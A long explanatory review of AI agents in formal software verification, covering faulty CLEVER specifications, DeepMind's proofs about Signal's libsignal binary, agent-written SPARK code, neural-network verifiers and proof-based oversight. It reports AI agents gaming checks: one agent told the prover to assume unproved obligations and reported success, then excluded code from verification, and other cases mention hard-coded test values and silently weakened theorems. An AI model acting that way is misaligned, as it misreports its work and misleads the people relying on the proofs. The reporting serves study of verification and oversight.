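### Faults in the reference specifications

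People also write bad specifications. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted all the findings. Earlier researchers had flagged only 18 tasks by testing the specifications on sample inputs.

In 15 of the 80, the writer had used "and" where the meaning was "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list whenever the list isn't empty:

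```
intended:  xs ≠ [] → result = largest xs
written:   xs ≠ [] ∧ result = largest xs
```

For an empty list, the second line is false whatever the result is, so no program can satisfy it. Another 12 faults came from the order in which Lean applies operators, and 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the English description. Two tasks were impossible because they depended on unsolved problems, one on the Collatz conjecture and the other on a question about prime Fibonacci numbers.

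Faulty reference specifications explain much of the difference between Claude's two scores on CLEVER. CLEVER's own rule requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to the reference, and under that rule Claude completed at most 59 of 161 tasks. It completed 151 of 157 when a specification counted as long as Claude judged it valid. The researchers inspected these judgements and found them reliable, but an agent's opinion of its own specification is weaker evidence than a proof.

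English descriptions often leave open what a function should do with unusual inputs, so a reasonable specification can differ from a sound reference. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 tasks where its second attempt hadn't matched the reference. Claude produced 290 specifications, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

CLEVER's rule can also accept a bad specification. Two specifications count as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other, which is automatically true when no program can meet either. Claude proved two equivalences between specifications that no program could meet.

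Proving a program correct often did not reveal that the specification was faulty. On 34 of the tasks with faulty references, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This happened more often when the fault weakened the specification, which is also the kind of fault that lets a wrong program pass.

AI agents can now find most proofs about small programs once somebody has stated the theorem, and the results on Iris suggest that they can also do this for some very hard theorems. The benchmarks provide much less evidence about whether an agent can state the right theorem for a new program. CLEVER, one of the few designed to measure this, compares the agent's theorem statements with human-written ones, about half of which were wrong.

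## Case reports of AI agents verifying software in use

A benchmark comes with a program and usually a theorem to prove, but engineers who want to verify a real product have to decide for themselves what to prove. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its agents had proved security properties of the compiled machine code of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

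*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people and an agent write specifications in Lean, and other agents search for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the specification that people approved. In four weeks the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, more than 30 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The researchers call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

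### What Signal promises

Signal keeps changing its encryption keys so that a stolen key is of limited use. The simplest way to do this is to compute each key from the last one with a function `h` that nobody can run backwards, and then delete the old key:

```
k2 = h(k1)
k3 = h(k2)
k4 = h(k3)
```

A thief who copies `k3` from a phone can compute `k4` and every later key, but not `k2`, so earlier messages stay secret. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. To protect later messages too, the two phones have to mix in a fresh secret `r` that the thief hasn't seen, so that `k4 = h(k3, r)`. This recovery is called post-compromise security. Mixing in `r` doesn't help while the thief still has access to the phone, because the thief sees `r` too.

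Signal's mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, is more elaborate and includes a component designed to resist quantum computers. A handshake called PQXDH sets up the first shared key, even if the recipient is offline. The proofs cover both and establish forward secrecy, post-compromise security, the secrecy of the handshake, and authentication, which means nobody can impersonate the other person. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the handshake's authentication still depends on a classical assumption, so "post-quantum" applies only to its secrecy.

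The paper contains both of the usual kinds of cryptographic proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and puts an upper limit on the chance that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

### A processor written in Lean

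A theorem about machine code needs a definition of what each instruction does. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents wrote these definitions for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors. They also described registers, memory, system calls and the way Linux runs a process. A much simplified definition of one instruction, which isn't DeepMind's, could look like this:

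```
def add (d a b : Reg) (s : State) : State :=
  { s with
    regs := s.regs.set d (s.regs.get a + s.regs.get b)
    pc   := s.pc + 4 }
```

Here `s` is the machine's state before the instruction runs. The function returns a new state in which register `d` holds the sum of registers `a` and `b`, and `pc`, the address of the next instruction, has increased by four bytes. Everything else stays the same. The definition is a pure function, as in AutoCorres's translation of C, so equational reasoning also works on machine code.

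For example, `add x0, x0, x0` doubles register `x0`. Suppose the register starts at n and the processor runs this instruction three times:

```
x0 = 2n     after the first
x0 = 4n     after the second
x0 = 8n     after the third
```

This is a machine-code version of `octuple`. For unsigned 64-bit numbers, the result is exact if n is below 2⁶¹. A compiler would probably use a single shift instruction instead, so the proof would need different steps even though the source code was the same.

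DeepMind's theorems apply to one compiled binary, so even a new version of the compiler may mean repairing the proofs. But anyone who relies on the theorems doesn't have to trust the compiler, whereas users of the SymCrypt proofs that Ho and colleagues describe still do.

Most of the work was in this lower layer. Tom's Hardware attributes about 1.2 million lines of Lean to reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to reasoning about the binary. The model of the processor must also be correct. A mistake in it, like the missing limit in CompCert's description of the PowerPC, could let the agents prove something false about real chips.

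### Choosing what to prove

A security specification has to state what the attacker can do. Forward secrecy would be trivially true if the specification never allowed the attacker to steal a key, and post-compromise security would be impossible to prove if it allowed the attacker to keep control of the phone. The researchers have to decide which attackers matter, because they can't use Lean to work that out.

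ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), a news article that quotes DeepMind's announcement at length, says that human experts reviewed every specification before agents running on a Gemini model wrote the proofs. Agents then audited the result and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it comes to about 65,000 lines, which is a lot to read carefully in four weeks.

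The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but about three times the length of the seL4 kernel. Few Signal users will check these definitions themselves.

The team spent most of its effort on specifications. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also write that specifying real code turned out to be a stress test for the published research on the protocol.

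Succinct, a cryptography company, had a similar experience when it used Claude to formalise a mathematical paper about its protocols. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs and became the main bottleneck for the people involved. One reason was that language models write Lean that works but is hard to read, which is a bigger problem in definitions than in proofs because people have to read the definitions. The project also found a mistake in the mathematical paper. Succinct had described one protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the claim it proves, but the protocol met only a slightly weaker standard. Succinct says the difference doesn't affect practical use.

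### Two old bugs put back

DeepMind's agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they examined. They would also have found none if the specifications were too weak or the checking was broken, as when IronFleet's verifier accepted every program. So the team took an isolated copy of Signal's code and put back two bugs that Signal had fixed. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

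Other news reports describe this test differently. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* say the system detected flaws in older versions of Signal and showed that those versions couldn't be verified. Failing to find a proof that the code meets its specification would be much weaker evidence of a flaw than proving that the code breaks it.

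The test therefore shows that the specifications rule out at least these two bugs. It is weaker evidence about bugs that nobody has thought of, since the researchers knew both of these in advance. A larger test could put back every security bug Signal has fixed in this code, or make random changes to the binary, and count how many the specifications exclude.

### The parts of Signal outside the proof

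EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a harness, a small program built around the library that implements Signal's encryption. The harness sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. Tom's Hardware overstates the result when it calls it "a complete formal proof" of the encryption code.

| Part of the system | Status |
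|---|---|
| One-to-one sessions and messages in the harness | Covered |
| The rest of libsignal | Not covered |
| Low-level cryptographic routines | Assumed to do what their specifications require |
| Processor and Linux | Assumed to behave like the Lean model |
| The Signal app and the phone it runs on | Not covered |

The assumption about low-level routines is probably the easiest to remove, because projects such as HACL* and SymCrypt already verify such code. The last row may matter more to users, because malicious code in the app could copy a message before libsignal encrypts it, even if every theorem about the library is true.

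ETV Bharat's headline also says the work proved WhatsApp's encryption. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the Signal protocol, so the reasoning about the protocol is relevant to both. But the theorems about machine code apply to a version of libsignal compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, so somebody would still have to verify the code those apps run.

### A chat client written in Ada

Chaudhuri and colleagues started with code that people had written, but in *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write the software as well as verify it. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, supervised agents that wrote security software in SPARK, the verifiable version of Ada. The software consisted of encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. Several of the protocol programs are prototypes, so this is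 a less direct test of verifying software in use, but Philipp gives more detail about costs and failures.

SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, breaks a proof into small conditions called proof obligations and passes them to SMT solvers. In this project it proved 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. A human-written hash map accounts for about a tenth of them. For everything else, the supervisor gave strategic advice and reviewed the results but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. Philipp began with GPT-5.5 and later switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality.

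The obligations don't all establish the same thing:

| Software | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES | Output matches a mathematical model | Published test values |
| X25519 key exchange | Output matches a mathematical model | Published test values; timing tests |
| Post-quantum encryption and signatures | No run-time errors | Published test values; timing tests for some |
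| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH protocols | No run-time errors | Connections to independent programs |
| Certificate authority | No run-time errors; parsers follow the required format | Tests of individual parts and over TLS |

Run-time errors include overflowing a number, reading past the end of an array and using a variable before it has a value. Ruling them out removes many of the bugs attackers exploit, but a program with no run-time errors can still compute the wrong answer. For most of the new cryptography and all the network protocols, nobody had proved that the code did what the standard required.

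### Two mistakes the prover missed

One such mistake was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key. FrodoKEM spreads a message over a grid of 64 numbers. The agent's code always put two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest version, where the message is 64 × 2 = 128 bits. The larger versions have messages of 192 and 256 bits, so they need three and four bits per number. GNATprove didn't report the mistake because putting in too few bits doesn't cause a run-time error. Published test values for the larger versions revealed it.

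Another was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two sides compute their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
standard:  HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:     HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the handshake, and X is a letter that identifies which key to make. GNATprove proved every obligation. The handshake also appeared to work, because it depends on H but not on these keys. But when Philipp's team tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had tested its code only against another copy of the same code, both sides would have computed the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

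This is a weakness of any project in which an agent writes both the code and the tests, and Philipp says nobody separately audited the agents' tests. He suggests having several agents work independently from the same standard and comparing the results. He also proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications. With those, the prover could have caught both the FrodoKEM and SSH mistakes.

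Agents also tried to get around the prover. While working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum standard, an agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. A reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice in the agents' instruction file. The agent then excluded code from verification in many places, using a setting that SPARK programmers legitimately need for code such as network connections. An automatic ban would have blocked those uses too, so people still have to check for misuse of the setting.

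The solvers could not prove two obligations, one about indexing bytes in ML-KEM and the other about rearranging bits in AES. Agents proved both in Isabelle after Philipp gave them a guide to it. Philipp also briefly asked an agent to prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science, but gave up because the agent had no tool for checking whether it was making progress.

### What the work cost

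ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and cost €150 in model fees. FrodoKEM alone took roughly six hours of supervision, which Philipp compares with the six weeks, or about 240 working hours, that a junior SPARK developer needed for similar code and a similar proof. That is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold after counting the time people spent on review and on improving the agents' instructions.

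Philipp calls this comparison with one junior developer illustrative. The proof shows only that the code has no run-time errors, which usually takes much less work than proving that the output is right. The agents also copied FrodoKEM's logic for each version instead of writing it once, and some comments didn't match the code, which could make later changes take more work.

DeepMind's costs are harder to judge. Infobae reports that Signal paid nothing and that Google wouldn't say how much the project cost. If the paper's nine authors had all worked on it full time for four weeks, they would have spent about 0.7 person-years, compared with 22.7 for seL4 and its proof. That estimate leaves out the cost of computing and perhaps the time it took to build AlphaProof Code. Tom's Hardware exaggerates the contrast by saying that seL4 took twenty years to prove, which confuses person-years with calendar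 years.

The number of lines isn't a good measure of the work either. The summary on DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines" of proof, about half the number in the paper. Agents may also write far longer proofs than people would, since they have little reason to keep a proof short if Lean accepts it.

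### Earlier proofs by people

DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller parts of its code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR, the post-quantum part of the Triple Ratchet. These proofs run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and report an error if, for example, a change could make the program crash. The engineers can maintain the proofs as part of their normal work. DeepMind's four-week project doesn't show whether they could also maintain 6.5 million lines of Lean.

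Signal Shot, a separate project launched in April 2026 by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the group that develops Lean, aims to verify the Signal protocol and eventually the whole app. The foundation's slides divide the early work into proofs about the protocol, proofs about individual functions translated by Aeneas, and a later stage that connects the two. DeepMind made that connection for part of libsignal by working from the binary instead.

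Agents can benefit even more when people have already verified the same program. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. CompCert's developers had spent about six person-years on a version of the original, but the agents, like Aria on Iris, could start from definitions and lemmas that people had chosen. The port is therefore better evidence that agents can translate a large proof than that they can design one.

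All these reports come from people describing their own projects, and failed attempts may again have gone unreported. Philipp says his agents completed every module they attempted, though he also describes their mistakes. DeepMind has released its specifications and proofs, so outsiders can rerun the checks and read the 26,000 trusted lines, but they can't check the project's cost in the same way.

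## Proofs about trained neural networks

DeepMind's and Philipp's agents verified code. A trained neural network has code too, but very little of it. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers `v`, multiplies it by a table of weights `W`, adds another list `b`, and replaces every negative result with 0:

```
relu z      = max 0 z
layer W b v = relu (W * v + b)
```

This is a pure function, and an engineer could verify a program that computes it just as they would verify other numerical code. The proof wouldn't show whether the network can recognise a stop sign, because that depends on the numbers in `W` and `b`. Training sets these by repeatedly adjusting them to fit examples, so no programmer chose any of them for a reason. A specification for sorting takes two clauses, but nobody knows how to write one for "this picture shows a stop sign", so there is also nothing to prove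 the numbers against. That difficulty is largely why people train networks for such jobs.

### Local robustness

Researchers therefore prove something narrower: for every input in a stated region, the network's output stays within a stated bound. The most common property of this kind is local robustness. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if

```
for every x′:   ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ   →   label(x′) = label(x)
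```

The condition on the left means that no number in x′ differs from the matching number in x by more than δ. If x is a photograph, every pixel may become slightly lighter or darker, independently of the others. This matters because attackers can often change a network's answer with alterations too small for a person to notice.

The formula compares the network's outputs only with each other, not with the correct answer. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of local robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby picture. The proof also doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

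### Advice for avoiding a collision

People can write better specifications when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. That was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units (a unit computes one of the numbers in a layer) and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

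*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) specifies properties for these networks that an aviation engineer could read and agree with. For example, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and angle. The paper's tool, also called Reluplex, proved two such properties for 42 of the networks.

Other properties were false. One was that if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeats that advice or reports no conflict. Reluplex found an input where it did neither, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property, about aircraft that are far away and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

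None of these properties rules out a collision. Ruling one out would require modeling how both aircraft move after the advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

The proof about `octuple` tracked the range of each value. This method, called interval arithmetic, can fail even on a network with two units. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5). To prove that y ≤ 0.6, we could try this:

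```
relu(x)         lies between  0    and 1
x − 0.5         lies between −0.5  and 0.5
relu(x − 0.5)   lies between  0    and 0.5
y               lies between −0.5  and 1
```

The upper limit of 1 is too high to prove the claim. It combines the largest value of the first term, which needs x = 1, with the smallest value of the second, which needs x ≤ 0.5. No single x gives both, but interval arithmetic doesn't record that the two terms share an input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods like this work well in practice but can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating ranges. An overestimate can't lead us to prove something false, though it can stop us from proving something true.

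Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem, because in each half both units follow a straight line:

```
if x ≤ 0.5:   y = x − 0          = x,   so y ≤ 0.5
if x ≥ 0.5:   y = x − (x − 0.5)  = 0.5
```

So y never exceeds 0.5. Without the algebra, the split wouldn't prove this, because interval arithmetic in the upper half would put the first term between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, which still allows y = 1.

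The weights can also make one network much harder to verify than another that behaves identically. The network 0.5 − relu(0.5 − x) gives the same y for every x, and for this version interval arithmetic immediately shows that y lies between 0 and 0.5.

### Up to 2ⁿ cases

Only one unit in the example needed a split. The input to relu(x) is never negative, so that unit always passes it on unchanged. A unit is undecided if its input can be either negative or positive within the region. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that could be as many as 2 × 10⁹⁰.

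A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that we can easily check whether a given input breaks the property, by running the network, but finding such an input is as hard as many other famous problems for which nobody has a method that is always fast. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This is a milder obstacle than Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for ordinary programs, because trying every case does eventually give an answer for a ReLU network.

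Reluplex solves many problems without trying most of the cases. It extends simplex, a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints, and at first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after splitting about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could settle the rest from the ranges it had computed. It took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple properties, while the general-purpose solver Z3 solved none of them in four hours.

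Larger regions are harder to verify because they leave more units undecided. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but needed about four hours with δ = 0.1.

### The 2026 competition

Neural network verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when one ACAS Xu property took Reluplex 50 hours. In 2026, three tools in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these verifiers, solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

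The competition's main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won by solving 3,164 tasks (94%). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108 tasks solved.

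α,β-CROWN puts straight lines above and below each undecided unit. For any slope a between 0 and 1, relu(z) is at least a × z. Applied to the second unit of the small network above, this gives

```
y ≤ x − a × (x − 0.5)
```

With a = 0, the limit is x, which can be as large as 1. With a = 1, the limit is 0.5, which proves the result without splitting any units. The tool searches for good slopes and splits units when the best lines it finds are still too loose.

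The table shows some of the benchmarks, which are groups of related tasks.

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in stated situations | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for a whole region of encoded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same label after small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
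| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | Generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after changing each pixel by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters (weights and other trained numbers) in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Some VGGNet16 tasks, by contrast, change only one pixel, and the cGAN networks have only five inputs.

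The overall score of 94% depends heavily on which tasks people submitted. Nearly a third came from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple solved 46% of all tasks. But the designers of the vision transformer benchmark removed properties that a basic method could easily prove, so α,β-CROWN's score of 123 out of 200 on that benchmark understates what it could do on a random selection.

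Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. One such network in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the label was right and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

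### Verifiers that give wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track, for a total of 1,135. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 of them, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark of hidden counterexamples that its team had designed. Vibecheck gave none. Ladner and colleagues don't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples, so we can't tell how many of these errors would have led somebody to trust an unsafe network.

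False proofs may also have gone unnoticed. For most tasks, the organisers don't know the right answer, so they can reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had already removed most properties with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's results may have been correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the competition had no independent check of the 200 reported proofs.

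In Lean, a small kernel would check a proof about a trained neural network. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that another program can check.

Rounding creates a further gap between the proof and the running network. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but real networks use floating-point numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds them. If a network meets its specification only by a tiny margin, the proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

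### From pictures to text

Language models are transformers too, but far larger than the ones in the competition. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. Kimi K2 is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16 and 13 million times that of the larger vision transformer. Companies often don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

Regions are also harder to define for text, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 1/255. The safeNLP benchmark instead uses an existing language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Its designers took sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, generated variations with the same meaning, and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier then checks whether a small network puts every point in the box into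 the right class. It found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small network, not the much larger model that encodes the sentences.

Researchers are trying to extend these methods to language models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper in which NeuralSAT's developers work towards verifying large GPT models.

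### Proving how often a transformer is right

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how often a transformer gives the right answer across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

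There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to try them all. This shows that the transformers are right 99.92% of the time on average, but the work grows roughly 64-fold with each additional number in the input.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied how the transformers compute their answers, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In a transformer, attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to the result. These transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copy the number that gets the most. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 3.4 / (3.4 + 3) = 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s together.

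The order of the numbers makes almost no difference, so a proof can assume the worst order instead of checking every order. It can also use inputs with at most three different numbers to draw conclusions about all inputs. The table shows the effect of using more of the explanation.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
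| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation and check fewer cases | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and still gives a useful result. The third is shorter still but proves much less, even though the transformers are just as accurate as before. It is weaker because the explanation leaves out small, irregular effects in the weights, so the proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way.

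This problem gets worse as a network grows. If a hundred unexplained effects each add or subtract 1 at random, they typically change the total by about 10, but a proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for a change of 100. Gross and colleagues call such errors a key challenge for their method, because over many components they can make the bound useless.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that use the method, by Wu and others and by Jaburi and others. It presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations of neural networks, since a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Testing explanations may be a more realistic use of these proofs for now than guaranteeing how a large model behaves.

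### Provable statements about a large model

It is easier to prove that someone ran a large language model correctly than that its answer is good. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which proves that a computer carried out the calculations of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as specified. The proof takes less than 25 seconds to make and is only about 101 KB. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a provider hadn't secretly substituted a cheaper model. zkGPT doesn't yet handle long answers, and a correctly computed answer can still be false or harmful.

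Exhaustive testing works for a fixed list of prompts if the model's output doesn't depend on chance. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to test.

A proof could also cover a small network attached to a large model, such as a filter that classifies encoded prompts. But the methods above can't prove that a large language model will never help somebody build a weapon. Even a much faster verifier would still need a formal specification that separates dangerous answers from ordinary chemistry.

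## Arguments for verifying the software that AI writes and runs on

Ordinary software is an easier target for proof than a large neural network, and AI agents now write a great deal of it. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that they should have to prove their code correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, comes to much the same conclusion. Their argument has four steps:

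1. AI writes code faster than people can review it.
2. Code can pass a fixed set of tests without being correct.
3. A machine can check a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.
4. AI is making proofs cheap.

All four are at least partly true, but the first two are also the main reasons companies give for buying better testing tools.

### More code than anyone can read

To show how fast AI writes code, De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to read it once. De Moura also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who admitted to accepting AI's changes without reading them, at least for code he doesn't much care about.

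Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, accepts this step. In the podcast interview *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (Signals and Threads, 2026), he says that ten coding agents won't make him any faster if he can't review and merge what they write. His interviewer, Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, points out that another way around the bottleneck is to arrange things so that less of the code has to be right. Someone who asks an agent for a throwaway tool to analyse a program can tolerate a few mistakes. So the speed of AI is a reason to have machines check important code, but not a reason to prove all code correct.

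### Code that only passes the tests

*The Specification Spectrum* gives two ordinary tests for a sorting function:

```
my_sort([1, 3, 2])  == [1, 2, 3]
my_sort([1, 0, -5]) == [-5, 0, 1]
```

A function that just stores these two answers would pass. According to de Moura, Anthropic's compiler similarly contained values hard-coded to satisfy its tests. Property-based testing catches such functions by running them on thousands of random inputs and checking a general property of each result. But the property in the same example is only that the items are in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would also pass.

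Real test suites have such gaps too. Amrollahi and colleagues describe bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, for which a formal specification can distinguish the faulty code from the later fix but the project's own tests can't.

Useless code can satisfy a vacuous specification, so De Moura's conclusion that a proof "cannot be gamed" is too strong. Wilson suspects that strict checkers may even encourage code that passes without being useful. He says older tools that generated programs from specifications behaved like "evil genies", because the programs met the specification exactly but weren't what the user wanted. Language models are better at inferring what people mean, but Wilson expects an agent to drift towards whatever passes if a checker keeps rejecting its work, with formal verification as much as with tests. He has no measurements to support this, though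 the agents in Vero that replaced a difficult algorithm with a less efficient one fit his prediction.

### Checking the question instead of the answer

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) presents proof as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check directly. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is hundreds of pages long and few people can follow it, but the statement is short. If an AI wrote a proof in Lean, Lean's kernel would check it, and a person would only have to check that the Lean statement means the same as Fermat's.

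Kleppmann thinks writing proofs about code is one of the best uses of language models, since it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense" when a checker rejects every invalid proof. This holds only if the model doesn't change the theorem. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, so someone has to compare the final statement with the original, either by hand or with a tool such as Comparator.

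Statements about software are also much longer than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. Miranda's approach still saves most of the reading, but he acknowledges that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. He sees no reason in principle why formal statements couldn't cover feelings and relationships, though the successes so far concern much narrower questions, such as whether a program writes outside its own memory.

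### What a proof costs now

Kleppmann argues that so few companies verify software because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them. He adds that users often bear the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proofs.

Proofs have recently become much faster to produce than they were for seL4. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the post's author several months by hand, though Claude's job was easier because it could adapt that proof's method. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool built by researcher Chuyue Sun and her colleagues completed a verification project for Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months.

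The largest effort is a joint project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such libraries with fuzzers. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude converted the existing fuzz tests into specifications, so nobody had to write them from scratch. A fuzz test looks for an input that makes the code fail, and the corresponding theorem is that no input within stated limits does.

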